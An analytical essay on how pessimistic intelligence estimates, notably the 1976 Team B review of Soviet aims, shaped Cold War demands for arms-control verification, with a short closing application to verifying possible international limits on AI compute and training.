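# Team B, worst-case estimates of a rival, and demands for verification: from Soviet missiles to Chinese and American AI

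## How does an estimate of a rival's strength affect what counts as enough verification?

Arms control verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep to its limits. Whether the checking is good enough depends partly on what satellites, radars and inspectors can find. It also depends on how likely the other side is to cheat and how much harm its cheating could do. To judge that, a government relies on intelligence estimates, which can be wrong. During the Cold War, American critics of arms treaties with the Soviet Union argued that the available means of verification fell short. They drew on pessimistic estimates of Soviet strength and intent, including those of Team B, a panel of outside experts that reviewed US intelligence in 1976. The United States and China could face the same difficulty if they ever negotiate limits on artificial intelligence.

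### Best estimates and worst cases

The US government's most formal statement of its view of a rival is a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' agreed written judgment on a question, with dissents noted. Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* gives a history of the Soviet estimates. From late 1950 until 1973, an office of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) drafted them with material from the intelligence branches of the armed services. In August 1951, the Director of Naval Intelligence dissented from a guarded text, writing that Moscow was unlikely to choose general war in 1952. The agencies did not jointly reach a similar view until the following January.

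A best estimate describes what a rival most likely has or intends, and how uncertain that is. A worst-case estimate describes the most the rival could have or intend without contradicting the evidence. According to Garthoff, nobody in Washington directly asked which of the two should guide policy, and intelligence officers often settled the question themselves by leaning toward the most plausible bad case. They reasoned that an underestimate could end in defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to more defense than the country needed. Garthoff objects that they treated Soviet plans as fixed. If Moscow was partly reacting to American forces, an American buildup against an exaggerated threat could help make that threat real.

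The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is the standard example of the difference. In December 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, an NIE projected up to 500 Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by mid-1961. The Soviet Union had four in 1961. Garthoff blames a shortage of information and a habit of filling the gaps with pessimistic assumptions. When Soviet engineers stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959, CIA, Army and Navy analysts inferred that the missile had unsolved problems, while Air Force analysts inferred that it had none and was already being deployed. Satellite photographs did most to settle the argument in 1961.

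Estimators also made the opposite mistake, undercounting Soviet ground troops and medium bombers in the early and middle 1950s. The Soviet ICBM force did reach 1,450, the top of the Air Force's forecast for 1966, but not until 1971.

### What the 1972 agreements asked of monitoring

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, restricted defenses against missiles. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

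Both relied on "national technical means", a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, which monitor a treaty without entering the other side's territory. The phrase first appeared in the ABM Treaty, and SIPRI's *Technology and politics* notes that none of the treaties using it defines it. American negotiators did not want to list their more sensitive systems, and by American accounts the Soviet side did not want to legitimize US listening posts in third countries. The parties promised not to interfere with each other's means of verification or deliberately hide things from them. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, considered questions of compliance.

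The treaties' limits depended on what monitors could see. The SALT agreements counted launchers because satellites could find them. Counting warheads would have required on-site inspection, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* points out that Moscow refused this.

Milburn and Watman (1979) wrote *SALT II* for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio on the second SALT treaty, which the two sides signed that June and the United States never ratified. They put the resolution of the newest satellites at six inches to a foot from 100 miles up. Cloud and turbulent air made it worse, but infrared sensors and radar covered night and bad weather. They also calculated the chance of detecting a forbidden new weapon. Such a weapon passes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and American sensors had some chance of noticing every stage after the first. Even if that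 chance were only one half at each of the four, the program would escape notice about 6% of the time. This calculation assumes that the stages are independent. A state good at hiding its tests may also be good at hiding its factories, so 94% may overstate the chance of detection, although Milburn and Watman thought the starting figure of one half was far too low.

Treaty planners worried most about breakout, in which a state rapidly exceeds a treaty's limits using capacity it prepared while the treaty was in force. Even an unlikely breakout could matter a great deal in deciding how much verification was enough, because its consequences could be so large.

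### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

Nixon used "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the SALT delegation, and in 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into the law governing the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The House had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous. According to SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a 1985 book chapter by Allan Krass, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations considered a treaty adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any cheating that created a significant military risk, or upset the strategic balance, early enough for an effective response.

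Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, defended SALT II on this basis with what he called a "double bind". Cheating small enough to stay hidden would bring too little military gain to justify the political risk, while cheating large enough to matter would be discovered in time. The argument depends on both arsenals being very large and roughly equal, so that only a big effort could change the balance. According to a Department of Defense history, the Nixon administration had also entered the talks on the premise of parity. Anyone who thought the Soviet Union was pulling ahead had reason to doubt that premise and the verification standard that depended on it.

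The Reagan administration changed the word to "effective". Eugene Rostow, the first director of its arms control agency, said negotiators would start with the limits that mattered strategically and then devise whatever measures were needed to verify them, even if satellites and radars alone were not enough. They would also seek provisions that made ambiguous situations less likely.

Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms adviser, defined what counts as enough verification during the Senate's 1988 hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. If the other side exceeded the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States had to detect this early enough to respond effectively and so "deny the other side the benefit" of cheating (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). Apart from the last clause, this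 is nearly the same as the 1970s definition.

Krass, writing three years before Nitze's testimony, thought the new word, "effective", was "little more than a semantic and symbolic device". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group that favored the change, considered "effective" the more stringent standard because it stressed on-site inspection. Krass is right about the definitions, but the practice did change. The INF Treaty brought American inspectors to Soviet sites, including a permanent post at the Votkinsk missile factory.

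Even so, the administration defended the treaty with an argument very like Brown's. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reported that Nitze told senators no regime could guarantee against a few hidden missiles, but that hiding a militarily significant force would carry great cost and risk. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* records the argument that the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train crews for them or maintain their bases without detection. The wording changed more clearly in 1992, when Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations, even those that posed no immediate risk.

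None of these formulas defines "significant." An Arms Control and Disarmament Agency publication listed four factors, none of them about satellites' capabilities, that decide when verification is adequate: how friendly or hostile the states are, how much risk a violation would pose, how easily the victim could respond, and what political benefit the treaty brings.

### A simple model of the demand

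The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers, and not a record of how any government decided. It borrows the usual definition of risk, the probability of an event times the size of its consequences. Let q be the chance that the rival cheats, d the chance of detecting it, L the loss from undetected cheating and B the benefit of the agreement. Cheating goes undetected with probability q(1 − d), so the expected loss is q(1 − d)L. The state accepts the agreement if

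q(1 − d)L ≤ B.

Dividing by qL and rearranging gives the detection rate it must demand:

d ≥ 1 − B/(qL).

If qL is no larger than B, the state needs no verification. Suppose B is 10 and two officials in the same government disagree about the rival.

| | Milder view | Darker view |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cheating, q | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Loss if undetected, L | 100 | 400 |
| qL | 20 | 320 |
| Detection rate required, d | 50% | about 97% |

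The two columns use the same evidence about monitoring and differ only in the view of the rival, yet the tolerable chance of missing a violation falls from one in two to one in 32. Changing only q or only L would have raised the required chance of detection to 87.5%. Milburn and Watman's 94% would easily meet the first official's requirement but not the second's.

The second official's position is reasonable. If the more pessimistic view is correct, a treaty with 50% detection has an expected loss of 160 and a benefit of 10, so the state should refuse it. Demanding a high level of verification is justified when the estimate behind it is accurate, which is why the quality of the estimate matters so much.

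The model also shows how caution differs from worst-case reasoning. If a monitoring system misses one violation in 16, as in Milburn and Watman's calculation, the expected loss is 1.25 on the milder view and 20 on the darker one. A government unsure which view is true should weight the two losses by how likely it thinks each view is. On these numbers, it should sign if it gives the darker view less than about a 47% chance. A government that plans on the worst case treats that chance as 100% and refuses to sign.

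Real values of L depend on military doctrine as well as intelligence. People who believe that a secure ability to retaliate is enough for deterrence can tolerate fairly large shifts in the balance, while those who believe that superiority brings political leverage worry about small ones. Krass discusses a proposed ban on making nuclear explosive material, under which monitors could not reliably detect secret production below 1% of the US stockpile a year. That is a negligible share of the stockpile, but it is enough material for at least 1,000 weapons a year. Brown remarked that a president who called such a margin adequate would probably find himself on the front page of the *New York Times*.

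The estimated probability that a rival is cheating, q, does not necessarily fall as monitoring data accumulate. Krass describes a scheme in which a state moves a permitted number of missiles among a larger number of shelters and opens a random sample of the shelters to the other side's satellites. The same count can be statistically consistent with both compliance and cheating, so observers who expect compliance and observers who expect cheating can each take it as confirmation. He makes a similar point about the SALT compliance record. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations judged it excellent, but according to SIPRI, the Reagan administration rejected that judgment on the same evidence.

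The model treats q as independent of d, although a rival who expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. Some analysts thought even a 30% chance of detection might deter a secret nuclear test. The model also assumes that detection cancels the harm. Ranger's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* quotes Fred Iklé's 1961 warning that what deters a violator is fear of the victim's reaction, and that democracies might find it politically hard to react. Nobody can put a reliable number on B, since most of the benefit of arms control lies in a lower risk of war.

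A more dangerous rival would also build more without a treaty, so B, the benefit of limiting it, may grow along with the loss from its cheating. When a senator asked Brown whether his wife would be content to hear that he was "adequately faithful", Brown made the point more lightly, saying he supposed it would depend on the alternative. A larger B counts against the darker view because it lowers the required detection rate. If B rises from 10 to 40 in the right-hand column, that rate drops from 97% to 87.5%.

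### What an AI agreement might limit

An agreement on AI could apply to compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems), to the training of new models, or to their deployment, meaning their release into wide use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, gives examples. States might agree to cap the number of operations used to train a model, or to test each frontier model (one at or near the highest level of general capability) before deployment to see whether it could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. They would want verification because a state that held back could fall behind a rival that did not.

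The paper covers activity that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. It divides verification into confirming that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is, and confirming that the state has no large undeclared computing elsewhere, such as a hidden data center. Estimates of the rival matter most for the second task, because inspecting the declared sites alone cannot show that no others exist.

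## Why was Team B set up, and how did it reach its conclusions?

Team B grew out of a failure to predict the Soviet missile buildup. American estimators had overestimated the Soviet ICBM force until satellites showed in 1961 that there was no missile gap, and then they forecast too few ICBMs through most of the 1960s. Garthoff compares their forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union fielded.

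| Year of NIE | Forecast for | ICBM launchers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The Air Force, which had exaggerated most during the missile gap, did little better. In 1964 it forecast 600 to 900 launchers for mid-1970.

Estimates for the next year or two were accurate, because satellites could photograph silos under construction. For later years analysts had to guess what Soviet leaders wanted, and they assumed Moscow would consider a few hundred protected missiles enough to deter an attack. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, because the United States also wanted its missiles mainly for deterrence and was deploying more than 1,000. In 1969 the analysts finally treated rough parity as the least that Moscow would accept.

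### Wohlstetter's charge

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, used this record to make a public accusation in two *Foreign Policy* articles in the summer of 1974. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, he argued that the Soviet Union was rushing ahead while the United States was going backward. He was responding to many people's belief that Washington and Moscow kept each other arming by overestimating the other's forces and overreacting. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Wohlstetter also complained that nobody had said whether the race was in budgets, launchers, weapons, explosive energy or quality.

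Wohlstetter took his evidence from the annual statements of two Secretaries of Defense to Congress. In his second article, Wohlstetter (1974) counted 51 predictions in them about deployments the Soviet Union had not yet visibly started. These were a fair test of forecasting, because analysts could simply count silos already under construction. He concluded that the belief that Americans regularly overestimated Soviet deployments had spread during years when they were underestimating them.

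He was right about those years, but they followed a period of large overestimates, so the longer record shows errors in both directions. By 1974, with launcher numbers frozen since 1972, officials disagreed mainly about what the Soviet Union wanted its missiles for, and the agencies' old mistake about numbers became a reason to distrust their judgment on that question.

### From the first proposal to the leaks

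The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers including the physicist Edward Teller, shared Wohlstetter's suspicion. *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1978) describes what followed. In August 1975 the board's chairman, Admiral George Anderson, wrote to President Ford proposing a "competitive analysis" of the Soviet threat. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, suggested with the unanimous support of the agencies' chiefs that the board first examine an estimate already in preparation. The board did so and found weaknesses. Colby defended the 1974 and 1975 estimates in *Briefing Notes Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict Through the Mid-1980s* (1975) and sent the White House a copy because he worried that Ford might get a "very erroneous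 impression" of the estimates' accuracy.

The board tried again in April 1976, and George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby, agreed. By June he and the board had settled the ground rules, and board members helped choose the outside experts.

The experts formed three panels, on the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, on Soviet defenses against low-flying aircraft, and on Soviet strategic objectives. Their counterparts were the civilian and military analysts already writing that year's NIE on Soviet intercontinental forces, not a "Team A" created to match. The NIE was much broader than the panels' three topics, and the analysts disagreed among themselves about it. The two sides worked separately, then met formally three times to argue over the panels' drafts.

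The two technical panels' meetings went well, and the Senate committee thought those panels clearly helped. The panel on objectives made some useful technical criticisms, but neither side moved much on the larger issues. The committee partly blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents.

The agencies issued their NIE on 21 December 1976. Garthoff describes three competing views in the text. The CIA's drafters suggested that Soviet leaders hoped their forces would give them more freedom abroad. The military services saw the buildup as part of a planned drive for a dominant position in the world, while the State Department thought Moscow was trying not to fall behind in the quality of its weapons. Five days later the *New York Times* reported that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees", a claim the Senate committee called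 incorrect. In Garthoff's view, the exercise encouraged the military dissenters and made some of the CIA's language more cautious, but changed little else. The earlier estimates support him, since the CIA's drafters had already asked in 1974 whether Moscow was seeking a useful form of superiority.

The *Times* article was one of several leaks, which broke the instructions of both Bush and Leo Cherne, the board's new chairman. The Senate committee could not establish who was responsible, but the panel on objectives did want readers outside government. According to minutes filed with the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), the panel's leader, the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, promised on 2 December to press the board for the widest possible audience. Members discussed publishing unclassified articles or using the Freedom of Information Act,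 but Paul Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would distort and discredit the report.

### The panel on Soviet objectives

"Team B" usually refers to this third panel. Its full members besides Pipes were William Van Cleave, a professor; Daniel Graham and John Vogt, retired generals; and Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation. Its five advisers were Wolfowitz, from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency; Paul Nitze, later Reagan's arms adviser; the ambassadors Foy Kohler and Seymour Weiss; and Jasper Welch, a serving Air Force general. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) says openly that the organizers chose people known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

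Their mandate was to see whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the NIEs indicated, and if so, to explain the NIEs' errors. At their first meeting, on 18 August, members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief", according to the CIA minutes. A week later Pipes told them that if they reached a different view of the threat, they should argue it as strongly as possible.

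The members also agreed at that first meeting that the NIE rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as the idea that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. Pipes had not yet assembled the panel's library of documents, so their central criticism came before their joint review of the evidence. This does not prove that they ignored the evidence, since some members knew the estimates from earlier jobs.

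The panel had twelve weeks, and several members offered only a day or two a week. It admitted that the time was "insufficient" and that the report had flaws as a result. It also decided to describe what the Soviet Union was striving for without judging its chances of success or making a net assessment, which would have compared American and Soviet military strength.

### From American assumptions to Soviet aims

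Satellites and listening posts showed what the Soviet Union was building but not why. Team B argued that analysts had inferred Soviet motives from American attitudes, often without noticing. Because Americans tended to regard nuclear war as mutual suicide and military spending as a burden, the panel said, the analysts supposed that Soviet leaders wanted only to deter an attack and would gladly shift money to civilian needs. The panel used the term "mirror-imaging" for the assumption that a rival thinks and plans as one's own side does, and considered it perhaps the gravest cause of error in the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs).

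In February 1977 the intelligence community's own staff drafted a review, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), which upheld the accusation of mirror-imaging for the missile forecasts. It found that estimators had credited Moscow with a policy of "assured destruction", or deterrence through the threat of devastating retaliation, although Soviet writings available at the time indicated that Moscow had considered that policy under Khrushchev and dropped it in the mid-1960s. But the review did not find mirror-imaging everywhere the panel did. On antisubmarine warfare, for instance, the agencies had discussed how Soviet and American approaches differed and still reached a different conclusion.

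Showing that analysts had attributed an American motive to Soviet leaders does not establish what the Soviet motive was. Soviet leaders could have feared nuclear war for the same reasons Americans did. In one respect, the analysts of the 1960s had mirror-imaged too little, because their forecasts would have been more accurate if they had expected Moscow to want as many missiles as Washington had.

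Team B looked for the Soviet motive in what it called "soft" data, mainly military doctrine and the statements of Soviet leaders. This was sensible, because photographs can't show intentions. Garthoff describes an earlier success with this kind of data, when the spy Oleg Penkovsky supplied secret Soviet military journals in 1961 and analysts learned from them that senior officers disagreed about whether a general war would be short or long.

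The panel read such material on the assumption that communist rulers had to mean what they told their own officials, because otherwise they would confuse the people who carried out their orders. When Soviet spokesmen told Westerners that a nuclear war would destroy both sides, the panel assumed that they were trying to influence foreign opinion. This approach favored the panel's case because it accepted hostile statements as evidence and discounted reassuring ones. Doctrine also tells officers how to fight if war comes, which does not show that political leaders want one. Team B's own members disagreed about what to conclude from the same material. According to the CIA minutes, Graham said that Moscow was building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a "fringe benefit". Vogt answered that Moscow would rather avoid war and wanted forces large enough to make Americans hesitate to use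 nuclear weapons.

Team B next objected that the NIEs assessed Soviet weapons programs one at a time, so that each looked minor and readers missed their combined effect. The panel wrote ten short papers on subjects from missiles and bombers to civil defense and the economy, and in each one it concluded that the agencies had played down the danger. The CIA reviewers agreed that the estimates rarely offered an overview, but explained that officials had asked for separate reports on each force and had shown little interest in a broader one.

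Combining pessimistic estimates of separate programs can mislead. Suppose each of ten programs has an even chance of being as dangerous as the panel feared. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them are that dangerous is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. A single master plan behind them would make that chance much higher, up to one half. But the panel wanted to show that such a plan existed, so it could not assume one when it combined the estimates.

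The panel also sometimes asked the agencies for too much certainty. It objected that the evidence did not support an "indisputable" conclusion that Moscow had lost interest in missile defense. Very little intelligence could meet that standard. Graham himself, discussing another weapon at a September meeting, had warned against pushing intelligence "to prove the negative".

Team B inferred the Soviet Union's purpose from its combined programs. Moscow was hardening its command posts, preparing civil defenses and building more weapons than the panel thought deterrence required. The panel concluded that Moscow must believe it could fight and win a nuclear war, and connected this belief with an "undeviating" commitment to world domination. Forces well beyond a minimum deterrent do need explaining, and the agencies' own 1976 estimate said that Moscow wanted to come out of a nuclear war better placed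 than the United States. But a government that fears attack has as much reason to harden its command posts as one that plans to attack.

The main weakness of this inference was the lack of a net assessment. Whether the Soviet force was larger than deterrence required depended on the American forces it would have to survive and strike back against. Garthoff calculates that the Soviet Union added 1,050 strategic missile launchers and bombers from 1968 to 1972, and that the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years. If a buildup of that size showed that Moscow planned to win a nuclear war, it would show the same of Washington. The panel also discounted past Soviet caution, which it attributed to military weakness and expected to fade as Soviet strength grew.

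The panel had been asked whether a good case could be made for a more threatening view of Soviet aims, which meant asking only whether the evidence permitted that view. It went further and concluded that Soviet programs left "little reasonable doubt" that Moscow was determined to gain as much superiority as it could. To support that conclusion, the panel needed to show that the evidence fitted its account better than a milder one. The CIA reviewers accepted much of the panel's criticism of the agencies but found that it had "asserted, not documented" its own alternative.

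### The Senate report

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its findings in February 1978. It considered outside review of the estimates legitimate and wanted more of it, but concluded that the selection of the objectives panel's members had "predetermined" the outcome. It also faulted the panel for spending much of its time on old NIEs, when Bush and the advisory board had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 NIE. The committee found supervision of the panel fairly loose. It criticized both sides for defining strategic power narrowly and concentrating on military hardware, even though the panel had accused the agencies of neglecting Soviet purposes. The committee did not try to judge whose estimate of the Soviet Union was correct.

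Three senators added separate views. Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, called the exercise "camouflage" for a political effort to make the NIE bleaker. He wrote that one apparent goal of the exercise was a worst-case analysis. He saw value in such work but thought an NIE should rest on the Director's best judgment of what was likely to happen. He also rejected the idea that the agencies had stifled disagreement, noting that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department.

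Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, defended the choice of members. He argued that the advisory board wanted to know why earlier estimates had been too low, so it made sense to recruit people who had doubted them. He suggested that a similar review in 1962 might have recruited skeptics of the missile gap. This is a good reason to let such people write a critique, but a weaker reason to treat their agreement as evidence. People picked for a somber view would probably have reached a somber conclusion whether or not it was true.

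Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, thought the committee had avoided the main question. He argued that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy, so nobody can compare two estimates without asking which is right. As he told it, the NIEs had predicted that Moscow would not match the American missile force, then that it would not exceed that force by much, and then that it would not seek decisive superiority. The first two predictions had failed. The third concerned intentions, and in 1978 it was still in dispute.

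Moynihan proposed judging each line of argument by how well it predicted and explained events, and he thought the NIEs of the previous dozen years had failed that test. The test could not yet be applied to Team B because its warnings were mostly about the following decade, including a possible peak of danger between 1980 and 1983.

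## How far did Team B's claims hold up?

Later evidence makes it possible to apply Moynihan's test to most of what Team B wrote about Soviet weapons. The panel often wrote that something "could" or "may" happen, so a fair test has to separate its forecasts from the dangers it only called possible. Some of those dangers were worth raising even though they never occurred.

### The Backfire bomber and the SS-20 missile

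In 1976 the Soviet Union had just over 20 of its new Backfire medium bombers, at two bases. American agencies disagreed about whether the aircraft threatened US territory or only nearer targets such as NATO bases and China. Most thought it could fly out about 2,800 miles and return without refueling. A CIA study of twelve flights had recently put this radius at 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles, and a statement Leonid Brezhnev had made to President Ford implied about 1,600.

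Team B replied that the dispute over range had little practical importance because the Backfire could refuel in flight. Every Backfire Americans had seen carried a refueling probe, and with two refuelings even the shortest-range version could reach more than 3,000 nautical miles from base. The panel added that the United States planned to use its FB-111 bomber against Soviet targets, even though that plane's unrefueled radius was shorter than the lowest estimate for the Backfire.

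This was a good argument about what the aircraft could do. The panel had less evidence about what Moscow meant to do with it, and it fairly set out the evidence against its own view. The Soviet air force had few tankers, practiced refueling very little, flew the Backfire on relatively short missions and did not send it to forward bases such as Anadyr. The panel replied that Soviet factories were also producing the Fencer, a smaller aircraft better suited to NATO targets. It argued that they would probably build a substantial number of Backfires, perhaps 500 by early 1984, and that the Soviets would then have more of the two aircraft combined than they needed for nearby targets alone.

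According to Garthoff, the actual number of Backfires in 1984 was 235, less than half of what the panel expected, so most of the supposed surplus did not exist. The Soviet air force trained and deployed the bomber for missions around the edges of Europe and Asia, as the CIA had argued it would. Garthoff also says that Team B considerably overestimated the aircraft's range, although most of the agencies also accepted the 2,800-mile radius.

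The SS-20 was a mobile missile for targets in Europe and Asia. It had the same first two stages as the SS-16, a three-stage missile of intercontinental range, and almost certainly used the same launching equipment. Team B saw that Soviet crews could achieve breakout by adding the third stage, which would give the whole SS-20 force the range to hit the United States. A covered launcher would hide which missile it held. Team B was right to raise this possibility, since the intelligence agencies' estimates did not discuss it even though nobody in the agencies disputed that it was feasible.

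Team B also made a forecast that failed, expecting the SS-16 program to "continue apace" and Moscow to keep concealing how many components it made. The agencies expected the SS-16 to replace about 60 older missiles in silos and thought Moscow would probably give up the mobile version if a second SALT treaty required it. According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s, so even the agencies' modest figure was too high.

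The panel was more accurate about the SS-20 in its original role. It predicted a large deployment and suggested that Moscow wanted to remove any remaining NATO advantage in nuclear weapons for use in Europe. In an April 1981 survey, *The Development of Soviet Military Power*, CIA analysts concluded that Soviet forces had eliminated that advantage, partly by deploying the SS-20 and the Backfire.

### Missile accuracy

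Most American ICBMs were Minuteman missiles in hardened silos, and a Soviet warhead had to land very close to a silo to destroy the missile inside. One of the two technical panels of 1976 studied how close Soviet warheads could come. Pipes's panel cited that work when it complained that the agencies had underestimated Soviet progress. But the official estimate of 1975 had already said that Soviet missiles could "pose a major threat" to Minuteman in the early 1980s.

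The agencies underestimated Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s. They then overestimated it, as the changing dates in Garthoff's history show.

| Date of estimate | When Minuteman would face a high threat |
|---|---|
| 1973 | by 1982 |
| 1974 | 1981–85 |
| 1978 | 1980–81 |
| 1984–85 | early 1990s |

Garthoff says that Team B overestimated the accuracy of two Soviet missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. The agencies adopted similar figures after 1976, but he attributes the change to Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978, which seemed to go better than expected, rather than to Team B's arguments. Analysts discovered the mistake only in 1983. Until then, anyone comparing Team B's estimates with the official figures would have thought that Team B had been proved right. In its 1981 survey, the CIA even said that the newest Soviet weapons were more accurate than American ones.

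Even very accurate Soviet missiles would not have disarmed the United States. The 1973 estimate said the overall American deterrent would survive a threat to Minuteman, and a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft repeated the point in 1983. A large part of the reason was that Soviet missiles could not attack submarines that Soviet forces were unable to find.

### The search for submarines

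Navies mostly find submarines by listening for them. Soviet acoustic equipment lagged behind American equipment, and from the mid-1960s Soviet scientists also worked on other methods, such as detecting a submarine's magnetism or the disturbance it leaves in the water. The American estimates described this research as vigorous and well supported, but in 1975 they concluded that the Soviet Union had "little potential" for finding and tracking missile submarines in the open ocean over the next ten years.

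Team B thought nobody could be so confident. It assumed that neutralizing American submarines was among Moscow's highest priorities, and said it would be "totally uncharacteristic" of the Soviets to think otherwise. It then listed the money and effort Moscow had spent on the problem and noted that American scientists did not fully understand the technologies involved. The panel reasoned that so much effort ought to have produced something, and wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that Moscow might already have "deployed some operational non-acoustic systems" and would deploy more in the next few years.

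The panel cited no sighting of such a system. It took the size of the research program as a sign of success, and the lack of visible results as a sign that Moscow had hidden them. It did not consider the simpler possibility that the research had failed. The panel described only one technical advance, which American engineers had already made. It doubled the range at which an aircraft could detect a submarine's magnetism to a mile or more, which is still a very short distance in an ocean.

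The panel was more careful at the end of the same paper. It wrote that nobody could forecast Soviet prospects until neutral scientists had reviewed all the evidence, much of which the US Navy kept to itself, and that the chances of Soviet success "are not zero". This was sensible advice, but it did not contradict the agencies, since "little potential" also allows some chance of success.

The CIA reported in its 1981 survey that Soviet forces could not locate submarines in the open ocean, although the Soviet navy gave the task high priority. The agency expected their performance to remain poor through the 1980s. Garthoff, writing after the Cold War, says that the threat did not arise, so the forecast that Team B had called "unprudent and illogical" was correct.

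### Beams, lasers and missile defense

Team B also had to judge Soviet research on missile defense without seeing its results. Soviet laboratories were working on directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and beams of charged particles that might one day destroy missiles in flight. Team B acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether either would work, but still called the Soviet effort "difficult to overestimate" and inferred from its cost that Moscow expected success sooner than Washington did. This inference was sounder than the one about submarines, because spending on research is some evidence of what a government hopes to achieve, even when it is poor evidence of results.

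Garthoff argues that the panel overestimated the effort in the same sentence that called it difficult to overestimate. By 1981 the CIA thought the Soviets might have a few laser weapons for air defense and a space-based laser for attacking satellites in the late 1980s. It judged that progress on missile defense remained slow because missiles were difficult to detect, identify and hit.

Garthoff also faults Team B because the Soviet Union never fielded a mobile anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. This is a little unfair, because the panel wrote only that mobile equipment, combined with existing anti-aircraft missiles, "could produce a significant ABM capability", not that Moscow would build one. But the panel included such cautions in a paper meant to show that the agencies had underrated the danger, and a hurried reader would probably have taken this one as a prediction.

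### Civil defense

Team B complained that the summaries of the official estimates, which were all that most policymakers read, had ignored Soviet civil defense from 1966 until 1974 and then dismissed it in one sentence. Its evidence included a Soviet civil defense staff of 50,000, satellite photographs of shelters and emigrants' accounts of evacuation drills. The agencies partly agreed. Their 1976 estimate described the program as "more extensive and better developed than we had previously understood", although Garthoff says the CIA had begun to re-examine the evidence before Team B's criticism.

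The panel made a much larger claim about what the civil defense program could achieve. If the effort continued, it saw no reason why Moscow should not hold casualties in a nuclear war to an acceptable level and keep its political system intact. It described Moscow's goal as fewer than 10 million casualties. A 1969 Soviet manual stated that civil defense could keep losses to between 5 and 8 percent of the urban population, and the panel said that analyses by the US Strategic Air Command supported this.

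The CIA made its own calculations for the estimate of March 1980, which Garthoff reports.

| Soviet preparation | Immediate casualties | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | about 120 million | 85 million |
| City shelters full | about 100 million | 60 million |
| Shelters full and cities evacuated | 40 million | 15 million |

These figures come from a model and, like the Strategic Air Command's, depend on assumptions about the attack. They omit everyone who would have died later. Even in the most favorable case, which requires enough warning to evacuate the cities, casualties are four times the goal that the panel attributed to Moscow.

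The panel also thought that Soviet civil defense put the leadership's survival first, and the CIA's 1981 survey supports it on this point. The survey found that shelters could protect almost all political leaders and most key workers, but only about 10 percent of city residents.

Team B linked the Soviet civil defense program to the ABM Treaty. Moscow had stepped up the program at about the time it could foresee a treaty, and Team B inferred that the American promise not to defend cities against missiles had allowed Soviet leaders to seek their own survival and the destruction of their rival. Garthoff finds this inference not credible. The timing is weak evidence for it, especially since the treaty restricted Soviet missile defenses too.

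### Military spending and the economy

Team B's paper on the economy began with an embarrassing mistake by the agencies. Until 1975 they believed the Soviet Union spent about 6 to 8 percent of its gross national product (GNP) on its military. Then someone who had examined the Soviet military budget for 1970 described it to American officials, and the total was twice the agencies' estimate. The agencies concluded that their estimates had been off by this much for 10 to 12 years.

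The panel took the new figures as proof that civilian needs counted for little in Moscow. It wrote that defense had "an almost absolute first call" on "a large and expanding GNP". It added that competition from the civilian economy had not yet constrained Soviet strategic forces and was unlikely to in the foreseeable future.

But the same figures could also support the opposite conclusion. They raised the estimated cost of Soviet forces without adding to the number of missiles that satellites had counted. If those forces cost twice as much as Americans had thought, they were a heavier burden on the Soviet economy, and Soviet leaders had more reason to save money.

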